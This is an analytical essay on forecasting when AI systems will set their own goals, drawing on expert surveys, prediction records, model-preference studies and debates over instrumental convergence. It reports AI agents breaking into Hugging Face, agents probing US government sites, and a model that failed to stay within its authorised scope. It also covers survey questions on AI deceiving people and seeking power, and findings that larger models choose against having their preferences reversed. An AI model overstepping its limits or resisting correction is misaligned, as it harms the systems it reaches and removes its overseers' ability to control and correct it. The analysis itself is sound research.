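Forecasts from the people who build AI might be better evidence than a base rate, but no survey, forecasting tournament or prediction market seems to have asked them when an AI will reach the working milestone. Researchers have answered questions about related abilities, though, and some published forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are old enough to check.

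### The nearest questions

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its third survey, in October 2023, it asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Between 649 and 667 researchers answered for each trait (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The table shows some of the answers.

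| Trait of at least some leading AI systems in 2043 | Researchers' answers | Kind of goal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% said likely or very likely | Subgoal choice |
| Frequently surprise people with their behaviour | 69.1% said likely or very likely | None needed |
| Deceive people to achieve a goal when nobody intended it | Median of at least an even chance | Subgoal choice |
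| Explain their own actions accurately | Median of an even chance | None needed |
| Take actions to attain power | Median below an even chance | Usually subgoal choice |

None of these traits requires an AI to choose what to work on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, found an unexpected way to pursue a goal that OpenAI had set. Seeking power was the only one of the eleven traits with a median estimate below an even chance, and Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister. But an AI could seek power to complete an assignment, so even with a reliable date for that trait, we wouldn't know when AI will choose its own purposes. The question was also only about 2043, so the answers don't show whether researchers expected a trait to appear in 2025 or 2042.

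In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 61% of the researchers also thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI's choices. If they are right, questions about what an AI does will be much easier to settle than questions about whether its goals are its own.

Another survey, conducted in May 2024 with 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults, came closer to asking about purpose (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*). The questionnaire included a question on the earliest year in which AI would have "motivation and action", meaning that it has desires and preferences and acts on them. But the paper's main results give dates only for subjective experience, the capacity to feel and perceive the world from a point of view. The median researcher gave a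 25% chance that an AI would have it by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100, while the median member of the public gave 30% and 60%. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, both groups gave a median answer of 2050.

Like goal-setting, subjective experience has no agreed test and no record of progress, though an AI could have either without the other. The researchers' dates for subjective experience did not differ significantly from the public's, but their median probability that it would never happen was 10%, against the public's 25%. Perhaps building AI teaches people little about when it will start to feel, or perhaps the public had picked up the researchers' views from the news. The two groups' dates could easily be similar for goal-setting too, in which case an expert survey would cost more than a public one and add little.

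### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts' best-known questions are about when machines will be able to do everything people do. It asked some researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked others the same thing about occupations. Both groups had to say when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it.

| Year of survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
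|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet in 2023 the forecast dates for the two were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. They may also have pictured more physical work, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

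The blogger thezvi argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that the two dates can't both be right, and that readers should treat 2047 as the researchers' real view and 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with other years. He is right that the dates contradict each other. He prefers the earlier one because he thinks researchers reason more clearly about tasks, which is plausible, but the survey gives no independent support for it. Thinking through particular jobs might equally have reminded people of difficulties they would have overlooked.

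The format of the question also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance that the event would have happened after fixed numbers of years, such as ten or twenty. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Grace and colleagues got the published date of 2047, a wait of 24 years, by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves, with equal weight for the two formats. They had seen the same effect in earlier surveys, and they don't know which format is more accurate.

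Dreksler and colleagues also used both formats but found no significant difference between the answers. By contrast, Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question came with examples of unlikely events.

AI Impacts also estimated a date indirectly. Researchers said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the gap between AI and human performance had closed in that time. If a quarter of the gap had closed in five years, for example, all of it would close in twenty at that rate. According to Grace and colleagues, the median projection reached human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years researchers gave for every task and far from the 93 they gave for every occupation. This lends some support to thezvi's preference for the earlier date.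 But the method assumes steady progress, while most of the researchers said progress had sped up. It also treats areas such as "reinforcement learning" as if they were abilities that machines must acquire one by one.

A survey about goal-setting AI would have the same problems. Researchers might give one date for an AI that can pick a worthwhile chemistry project and a much later one for an AI that can replace the head of a chemistry laboratory, even though much of that job is picking projects.

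### Who answered, and what has changed since 2023

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants, 15% of the researchers it reached at working email addresses. All of those researchers had published at one of six leading venues. The survey offered each participant $50. Heavily cited researchers were less likely to take part, but Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor time in the field significantly affected the date participants forecast for AI being able to do every task. But participants who took their first degree in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else.

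Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of how AI Impacts framed the survey's questions and of the survey's funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The survey's results support the criticism of the framing, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that it keeps several wordings of the same question because earlier rounds showed that answers depend on the wording. The funding is a better reason to doubt how high or low the answers are than to doubt how they have changed over time, since AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions in every round.

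AI Impacts updated its 2023 figures with a fourth survey, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, so the gap has narrowed to 56 years. However, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, more than 18 months before publishing them and before any of the experiments on what agents do without a task. About 10% of the people it contacted replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found participants. Those researchers may know the most about unpublished work on agents that choose their own tasks.

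The forecast wait until AI can do every task fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey, although only eight years had passed. Most of the change came after 2022. A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because a forecaster who could foresee moving the date closer should already have moved it. Two large revisions in the same direction therefore hint that researchers react too slowly. However, two revisions are little evidence, and the first followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would have changed a good forecaster's mind too.

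### Forecasts of AI that improves itself

Among forecasts that give dates, the closest to the working milestone are about AI that does AI research, because a researcher has to decide what is worth investigating. AI Impacts notes that in a 2023 survey, the expected date for automating the job of AI researcher was about 25 years earlier than it had been fourteen months before. The same survey gave 19 years as the time until an AI could take a research question in machine learning, run a study and write a publishable paper. That task supplies the research question, so the AI would only have to choose subgoals.

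In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps create a better version of itself, which can then do the same with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought AI could do this already, 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. Only 2.9% said it would never happen.

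These people were describing the same AI systems in the same nine days, yet a quarter of them thought the event had already happened and more than a third thought it was at least three years off. Part of their disagreement must have been about what counts as the event, with some counting any AI that helps to write its successor's code and others waiting for one that could do the whole job. A question about when AI will "set its own goals" would have the same problem.

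The same survey asked about AGI, and 66% said that it exists or will within five years, while 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the researchers must have given both answers. The answers are compatible, because a breakthrough could come next year, but together they make a confident forecast about something whose timing is notoriously hard to predict. With 103 participants, each percentage could be off by almost ten points through chance alone, even if the sample were representative.

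Forecasts of when AI will improve itself are only indirect evidence of when it will choose its own goals. An AI that is told to build a better AI and chooses which experiments to run is choosing subgoals. If it can freely decide which research directions to spend a year on, that is close to task choice, though in a single field. It would choose a purpose only if it stopped treating better AI as the point of the work. A laboratory could also automate most of its research while people still chose the directions, as one would expect if agents remain worse at picking ideas than at carrying them out. The dates mentioned earlier, such as the Redwood Research author's median of early 2031 for parity in AI research, therefore don't translate directly into dates for the working milestone. The milestone could come later, if judging projects is the last part of research to be automated, or sooner, because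 it requires only worthwhile projects, not research that would go just as well without people.

### Dates from different methods

Grace and colleagues compare their results with other forecasts of human-level or transformative AI. In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, was 2039. In 2025, it was 2031. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043, and two AI risk analysts gave 2040 and 2060.

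Explicit models gave later dates. A model that estimates how much computing power AI needs by comparing it with the brain gave 2052, and one based on copying a brain into software gave 2064. Davidson's base-rate method gave a date after 2100, and a model based on the pace of research insights gave one after 3000.

The forecasts differ partly because they don't all concern the same event. Even so, the choice of method changed the forecast date by more than any survey's margin of error. People's judgements may give earlier dates because they can take account of this year's news, while a base rate changes only slightly each year, but this doesn't show that the judgements are better.

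### How past forecasts turned out

Leading experts have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, told the magazine Wired that a computer might beat the best players in about ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two years later.

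Such anecdotes are easy to cherry-pick, so it is better to collect predictions systematically. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the current predictions looked much like the ones that had already failed.

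Their finding is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of 15 to 25 years, which are near enough to be interesting but far enough away that nobody will soon ask the forecaster to explain a failure. The 2024 survey's forecast of 18 years is in that range. That doesn't show it is wrong, because if human-level AI ever arrives, a twenty-year forecast made about twenty years before will have been right. Most of the forecasts Armstrong and Sotala collected also came from people who chose to publish a date, and people with something striking to say are more likely to do so.

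Surveys partly avoid that problem by choosing whom to ask. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. Like Muehlhauser, they meant AI that could do most human jobs. The 2024 researchers gave 2042 for machines that beat people at every task and cost less, which is a much harder target. So expectations became more optimistic over twelve years, even though the date hardly moved. Neither survey can be graded yet because neither date has come.

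Some forecasts about other technologies are old enough to check. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy of technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate than those over longer ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, expert judgement produced the most forecasts of events that did eventually happen. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

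Long-range forecasts can still do well. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), checked what writers in the 1990s had said about the military technology of 2020 and rated the overall accuracy as quite high. Their study and Fye and colleagues' tested different things, so this need not conflict with Fye's result on long periods. If a device appears in 2003 or 2019, a forecast that armies will have it by 2020 is right, but a forecast that it will appear in 2010 is wrong. Kott and Perconti also found that accuracy differed greatly between technologies for handling information and those meant to have physical effects.

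### Recent forecasts about AI

Some forecasts about AI have also covered periods short enough to check. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute included 88 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier contests, and several dozen experts on AI and other risks. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. In July 2025, AI systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard.

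An event with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in every 43 cases, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on other tests in the tournament, and the 2021 forecast for the MATH test, described earlier, also underestimated progress. These misses aren't independent, since they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, which suggests that knowing the field helps in forecasting its near future.

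The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a rapid path to AI far beyond human ability. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measured progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, although most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, developments that the scenario fits into two years would take about three. The group deserves credit for making predictions precise enough to grade, but it graded them itself, and one year is a short test.

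The 2023 AI Impacts survey contains many more forecasts that people can start to check. The researchers surveyed expected that by 2028 at the latest, an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch without further human help. Judging by the large software projects that Redwood Research describes, AI probably passed that point early. When asked which occupations might be among the last to be fully automated, the same researchers most often named computing and mathematical jobs. Agents have made some of their fastest progress in writing software, but that answer could still be right, because automating the last tenth of a job may take longer than automating the first nine-tenths.

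### Why the errors run in both directions

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so adding some years to their predictions would not reliably correct them. Predictions like Simon's gave AI researchers their reputation for optimism, but AI reached the forecast milestones in Go and the Mathematical Olympiad earlier than predicted. Fye and colleagues found no general bias toward predicting events too early or too late.

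Some of this is chance, because the future shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model can make a forecast wrong in either direction. For example, a new training method brings the date nearer, and a shortage of chips delays it.

Forecasters also misjudge whether progress will speed up. Those who expect the next five years to resemble the last five will predict dates that are too late if progress speeds up, which is roughly what happened with the mathematics tests. *AI 2027* relied on AI accelerating AI research, so its dates would be too early if progress only continued at the same pace. A forecaster who corrects for one of these mistakes becomes more likely to make the other.

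The gap between a test and the work it stands for also makes some forecasts too late and others too early. Developers can practise on a problem with a checkable answer, so forecasters who see it as a sign of general intelligence will overestimate how long it will take to solve. Once an AI has solved it, people may assume that AI will soon do the rest of the job, and forecast that too early. For example, an AI that wins at chemistry quizzes might still be years from running a laboratory.

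### What this record can say about an unmeasured ability

Almost all good forecasts have depended on someone being able to recognise success. In Fye and colleagues' study, quantitative methods predicted timing best, but they need a series of measurements, and none exists for goal choice. That leaves expert judgement, which was better at predicting whether something would happen than when. If most AI researchers said that an AI would one day reach the working milestone, that would be reasonable evidence that it will, but any date they gave, such as 2035, would deserve much less weight.

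The record also makes forecasters look more accurate than they are, because graders can mark only forecasts that are precise enough to check. A prediction from 1995 that computers would "have minds of their own" by 2020 would be hard to mark right or wrong, so studies would probably leave it out. Forecasts about AI setting its own goals are often this vague. Their error rate is unknown and may be higher than any in the published studies.

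The wording effects give a rough lower limit on the uncertainty, because they don't account for the possibility that the researchers are wrong. Suppose a survey combined both question formats, as AI Impacts does, and found that AI researchers saw an even chance of the working milestone within ten years. In 2023, one format gave a wait about 1.4 times shorter than the combined figure and the other gave one about 1.4 times longer, so one format alone might have produced seven years and the other fourteen. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the wait almost four times longer, which would turn ten years into nearly forty.

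Narrower questions seem to get steadier answers. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions, moved only one year earlier on average. The date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date by which it could do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Distant dates have more room to move, and steady answers can still be wrong. But researchers would probably agree more, and change their minds less, if asked when an AI will choose a chemistry project that a panel of chemists rates as highly as a human colleague's, rather than when AI will set its own goals.

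## Does little dedicated research mean that arrival is far off?

Few researchers work on AI that sets its own goals. Whether this means such an AI is far off depends on how it would arrive. Goal-setting might need breakthroughs of its own, or it might come as a by-product of making AI more capable in general. The ability might also be mostly present already, and appear once somebody gives an AI a broad mandate, a lasting memory and permission to act.

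### Breakthroughs of its own

Little dedicated research means that arrival is far off if current methods lack something AI needs to set its own goals, if making AI more capable won't provide it, and if only specialists are likely to find it.

Many researchers think something is missing from current approaches. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI experts for a report in March 2025, and 76% of respondents thought scaling up those approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *General artificial intelligence*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, said in December 2021 that he had expected at least the beginnings of an answer by then, and added, "We have nothing." He called the successes of deep learning transformative but thought they had no bearing on general AI. In his view, intelligence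 is the ability to cope with situations that neither evolution nor experience has prepared you for, and language models avoid needing it by training on something close to every situation they will encounter.

If he is right, the laboratory AI could plan a standard catalyst study, because chemists have published thousands of them, but would struggle to spot a promising problem that nobody has written about. The Redwood Research agents roughly fit this pattern, since they were better at building software than at finding research ideas.

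Chollet has since shortened his own timeline. He had designed a set of puzzles, called ARC, that most people find easy and language models found very hard. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored about 76% on them, or 87% with more computing power, and Chollet acknowledged a significant breakthrough. His change of mind weakens the argument that a small field means a long wait. He had said that something was missing, and a company working on reasoning in general supplied it. The breakthrough that goal-setting needs might likewise come from people who don't specialize in goal generation.

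He has also argued that OpenAI's success set AGI back, because the leading labs stopped publishing and everyone else turned to language models. If he is right, that supports the case for a long wait, because an unfashionable idea could stay neglected however much AI research grew. But the need for a new idea also makes the date uncertain, since somebody could have the idea next month and today's computers might be more than enough to run it. A forecaster who accepts all the premises could start from the base rates for ambitious research goals, which gave a 3% to 11% chance of reaching the working milestone within ten years when counting from 1991.

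How much the number of researchers matters is partly an empirical question. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, funding, work on training data, progress in algorithms, and the fall in the cost of computing. Participants thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least.

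This is only weak evidence that headcount doesn't matter much. Estimates varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. Participants also thought every input had contributed substantially. And the inputs overlap, since algorithms don't improve without researchers.

Besides, losing half of a huge field is very different from having only a few dozen people to begin with. Suppose progress is proportional to $N^a$, where $N$ is the number of researchers, and that halving $N$ costs 30% of progress, which is an invented figure. Then

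$$a = \frac{\log 0.7}{\log 0.5} \approx 0.51$$

and a field with a hundredth as many people moves at about 9% of the speed. Work that takes the large field one year takes the small one about eleven. So researcher effort could be the least important input at the scale of the whole field and still be what holds back a tiny part of it.

### A by-product of general ability

Language models learned to write passable limericks without a research programme on limericks. Similarly, an AI that becomes good enough at planning, judging and acting may be able to choose its own tasks. In that case, forecasters can infer very little about timing from the size of the specialist field.

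To choose between ammonia and batteries, the laboratory AI needs something that favours one over the other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They took 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then treated the value of each outcome to the model as a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and chose these numbers to match the model's answers. The chance that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

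$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should pick $x$ about 92% of the time.

This formula described the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, such as preferring ammonia to batteries, batteries to dyes and dyes to ammonia. Models also gave free-form answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest ones named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Nobody seems to have tried to produce these results. The rankings of different models also became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues attributed to overlapping training data.

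There is a theoretical reason to expect cycles to disappear. A laboratory AI with the cycle above would switch from dyes to batteries, then to ammonia, then back to dyes, paying each time. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* suggests that such losses give an agent an incentive to reform its own preferences. A company whose agent wasted money like this would also have an incentive to retrain it.

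Critics have found that some of these preferences depend on how researchers ask. In one of the study's results, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reran the comparison with a neutral option, and GPT-4o then valued lives in different countries equally. The paper therefore warns against mistaking an effect of the test for a property of the model. This undermines the result about nationalities more than the result about coherence, because a model can be indifferent between some outcomes and still have firm preferences about others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable but their intensity doesn't, which shows only when the model is nearly indifferent. Studies reviewed in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making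 in Large Language Models* (2026) found that option order, personas and the wording of the task can all change what a model picks.

A more basic complaint is that stating a preference has no consequences for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. On work tasks, they tended to prefer scientific and technical jobs to real estate. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models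 for doing tedious work.

The models' favourite questions were ones that Wang and colleagues had written to elicit the kind of text models produce when free to write anything. The researchers call this a taste for "leisure", but it could equally be a tendency to write what the models were already likely to write. The experiments on agents without a task have the same ambiguity.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences motivate models to work harder. They first ranked outcomes by how much each of seven models preferred them, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either something the model ranked high or something it ranked low. Judges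 who didn't know which prize was at stake preferred the entries with the high-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is about chance.

The models could have done better, since judges preferred the resulting entry 77% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well. The prize also had some effect, because the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, which suggests that consequences affect a model's performance when it has been trained to respond to them, and that a ranking alone doesn't.

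None of this rules out an AI choosing tasks. The laboratory AI needs only a ranking of its options to pick ammonia. But a ranking that doesn't motivate the AI is a poor basis for six weeks of competent work, because the AI must notice when a project is failing and make the effort to rescue it. These tests also don't show that a model would come up with a worthwhile project itself, since the researchers supplied both options every time.

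General ability may not bring consistency on hard work either. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a paper led by Anthropic researchers, which found that a model's mistakes vary more from one attempt to the next as tasks get harder. The researchers expect future AI to cause accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. Kinne objects that their measure needs tasks with a correct answer. Choosing a research project has no correct answer, so the finding is at most a hint about how consistently AI would make that kind of choice.

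If goal-setting does come with general ability, AI should begin setting its own goals close to the dates forecast for AI in general. If METR's fastest trend continues, AI will be able to complete month-long assigned tasks by 2027, and AI Impacts' latest survey forecasts machines that can do every task by 2042. Both dates are earlier than a base rate for ambitious research goals would suggest.

### Would capable AIs converge on the same subgoals?

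An older argument also implies that independent-looking goals are a by-product of ability. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals lead to similar subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), written by campaigners against superhuman AI, describes the agents of summer 2026 as acquiring resources and investigating their own mortality, as one would expect if the thesis is right.

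Arepo (2026) replies, in an October post titled *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, that the instrumental convergence thesis has always been defined too vaguely to yield real predictions. The post criticises the use of the thesis to explain the Hugging Face attack. Arepo thinks that even on the most charitable reading, the thesis has predicted AI behaviour poorly, and that it is the kind of sweeping forecast, made before there was any evidence, that has seldom come true. Arepo is not an expert in the field and calls the post a work in progress.

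Professional philosophers have made narrower versions of the complaint. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence, including several mathematical theorems, don't establish a thesis strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because it's often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's ultimate goals. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney's formal definitions are a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but they mostly don't answer Arepo's complaint about prediction. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that such criticisms don't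 remove the safety concern but do change what its proponents have to show by experiment.

This dispute matters less for the arrival date than its intensity suggests, because an agent that seeks resources or self-preservation is still only choosing subgoals.

The instrumental convergence thesis usually includes the claim that a rational agent will protect its current goals, which would make AIs unlikely to revise their own purposes. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects this claim. If the laboratory AI gives up chemistry to work on the river's health, it hasn't neglected the means to any goal it still has. A rational agent can therefore change its purpose, though that doesn't mean it will. But Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to choose against having their preferences reversed, at least when choosing between written descriptions.

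### Waiting for permission

The remaining possibility is that AI could already choose its own goals well enough, but hardly anyone has let it. In that case, the date depends on when people decide to let it, which surveys can easily miss. Grace and colleagues, for example, told participants to count a task as feasible if a leading lab could implement it within a year "if they chose to", and to ignore whether the lab would.

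Some evidence suggests that arrival may not be far off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily worked once a prompt invited it to, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent.

But people have already given some agents a lot of freedom, and those in *OpenLife* and on the simulated island still struggled to sustain work of their own. Anyone can download a publicly released model, tell it to "do useful chemistry", and leave it running for six weeks. If only permission were missing, somebody would probably have demonstrated the milestone by now, although the companies with the most capable models restrict what users can do with them.

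Customers mostly want AI that follows instructions. Someone who pays an agent to process invoices doesn't want it to choose its own projects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* notes that a model's own preferences may not suit the person delegating a task, which gives developers a reason to train those preferences away or override them. The preferences also may not stop a model from doing the task. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the cases that matter.

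However, an obedient AI can still choose its own tasks. A drug company might pay well for an AI that could carry out the instruction "Do useful chemistry", which leaves the choice of tasks to the AI. Demand for obedience is therefore a strong reason to expect companies to prevent AIs from choosing their own purposes, but only a weak reason to expect them to prevent AIs from choosing tasks. The working milestone requires only that an AI choose its tasks.

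Some researchers would rather build AI with no goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. Goal-setting AI might never arrive if every developer built only such systems, but one developer building agents would be enough to change that. A user could also turn a good predictor into an agent with little extra work, for example by asking it every hour what an excellent chemist would do next and having a robot do it.

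Companies did withhold permission in 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government sites. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that holds back a model for overstepping its assignments is unlikely to let a model work without assignments. But OpenAI's August pause in part of its training lasted two weeks, and the company says it will resume the training it stopped in September once it is confident in additional safeguards. So far, the pauses suggest delays of weeks or months. A serious accident or a law could make the delays much longer.

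On this view, AI will set its own goals when someone decides to give it a broad mandate. That could happen next year if a company expects to profit from such mandates, or never if governments forbid them. Trends in AI capability would be of little help in predicting which will happen.

### Telling the accounts apart

The same test of project choice, given to each new generation of models, would help to separate these possibilities.

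| How goal-setting would arrive | What would favour this account | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Through its own breakthroughs | New models get much better at assigned work but no better at choosing projects | A general model with no special training chooses projects that chemists rate as highly as their colleagues' |
| As a by-product of general ability | Project choice improves whenever scores on assigned work do | A model's measured preferences still fail to predict what it works on when free |
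| By permission | An existing model chooses and finishes good projects as soon as it gets a mandate, memory and time | Agents with all of these keep going idle or repeating themselves |

The evidence so far suggests that general progress in AI is making systems better at carrying out projects. The same progress seems to be giving them stable preferences, but good judgement about which projects are worth doing is lagging behind. Nobody yet knows whether closing that gap will take a new idea or just a few more generations of models.

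The milestone could arrive through dedicated research or general progress, whichever succeeds first, so the size of the research field may have little effect on the forecast. Suppose dedicated research has a 3% chance of producing the ability within ten years, and general progress has an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.97 \times 0.70$, or about 32%. Adding enough researchers to double the 3% would raise the total only to 34%. A one-in-five chance that nobody grants a broad mandate in that time would lower the original 32% to 26%, a bigger change than doubling the dedicated field's chance of success. The number of specialists becomes decisive only for a forecaster who is confident that general progress will never supply the missing judgement. In that case, the same increase in researchers would double the total, from 3% to 6%.

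## Which indicators could show that arrival is near?

If the missing judgement could come from a new idea or from a few more generations of models, forecasters need to know what to watch. A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the forecast event happens, as air pressure tends to fall before a storm. Meteorologists trust barometers because they have compared the readings with thousands of storms. Nobody can test an indicator of the working milestone that way, because no AI is known to have reached it, so forecasters have to judge each proposed indicator by the reasons to expect it to change before the milestone.

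### What a good indicator needs

A useful indicator changes before the milestone arrives. Chemists' ratings of the laboratory AI's finished six-week projects could confirm that the milestone had arrived, but would come too late to give advance warning. Ratings of the AI's one-page project proposals might start rising a year or two sooner, because writing a good proposal is only part of the job.

An indicator also has to be measurable in the same way over many years. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. A yearly test that lasted two years would provide at most two yearly changes, but Farmer and Lafond's formula needs at least four.

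An indicator should be hard to manipulate. If regulators started counting the projects that a company's AI chose for itself, the company could change the count by splitting one project into ten or merging ten into one. A company about to sell shares has a reason to make its progress look fast, and one facing new rules has a reason to look cautious, so companies' own figures could be too high or too low.

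The indicator should also separate choosing goals from carrying them out. If the laboratory AI's projects get better, the AI may have learned to pick better problems or to run better experiments. An experimenter could tell these apart by having people carry out projects the AI chose and the AI carry out projects people chose.

### Asking experts for warning signs

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a method for finding early warning signs, which they call canaries. Surveys of arrival dates don't help much in finding such signs. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that these surveys can't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

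The organisers first collect milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers where the methods they use every day fall short, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines seem to lack. The organisers then turn each shortcoming into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking the machine-learning researchers directly what stands between today's AI and human-level AI, because that question is outside their expertise.

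Next, the experts draw a map of the milestones, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can draw separate maps and merge them in a discussion, or draw one together and vote when they disagree.

A milestone is a canary if it has many outgoing arrows, because reaching it makes many others possible, or if it is the only route to something important. On a map for the laboratory AI, "keeps an accurate record of what it has tried" might have arrows to "notices that a project is failing", "avoids repeating itself" and several more. "Predicts which results other chemists will find useful" might have only one arrow, to "chooses worthwhile projects", but if no other route leads there, it deserves watching just as closely.

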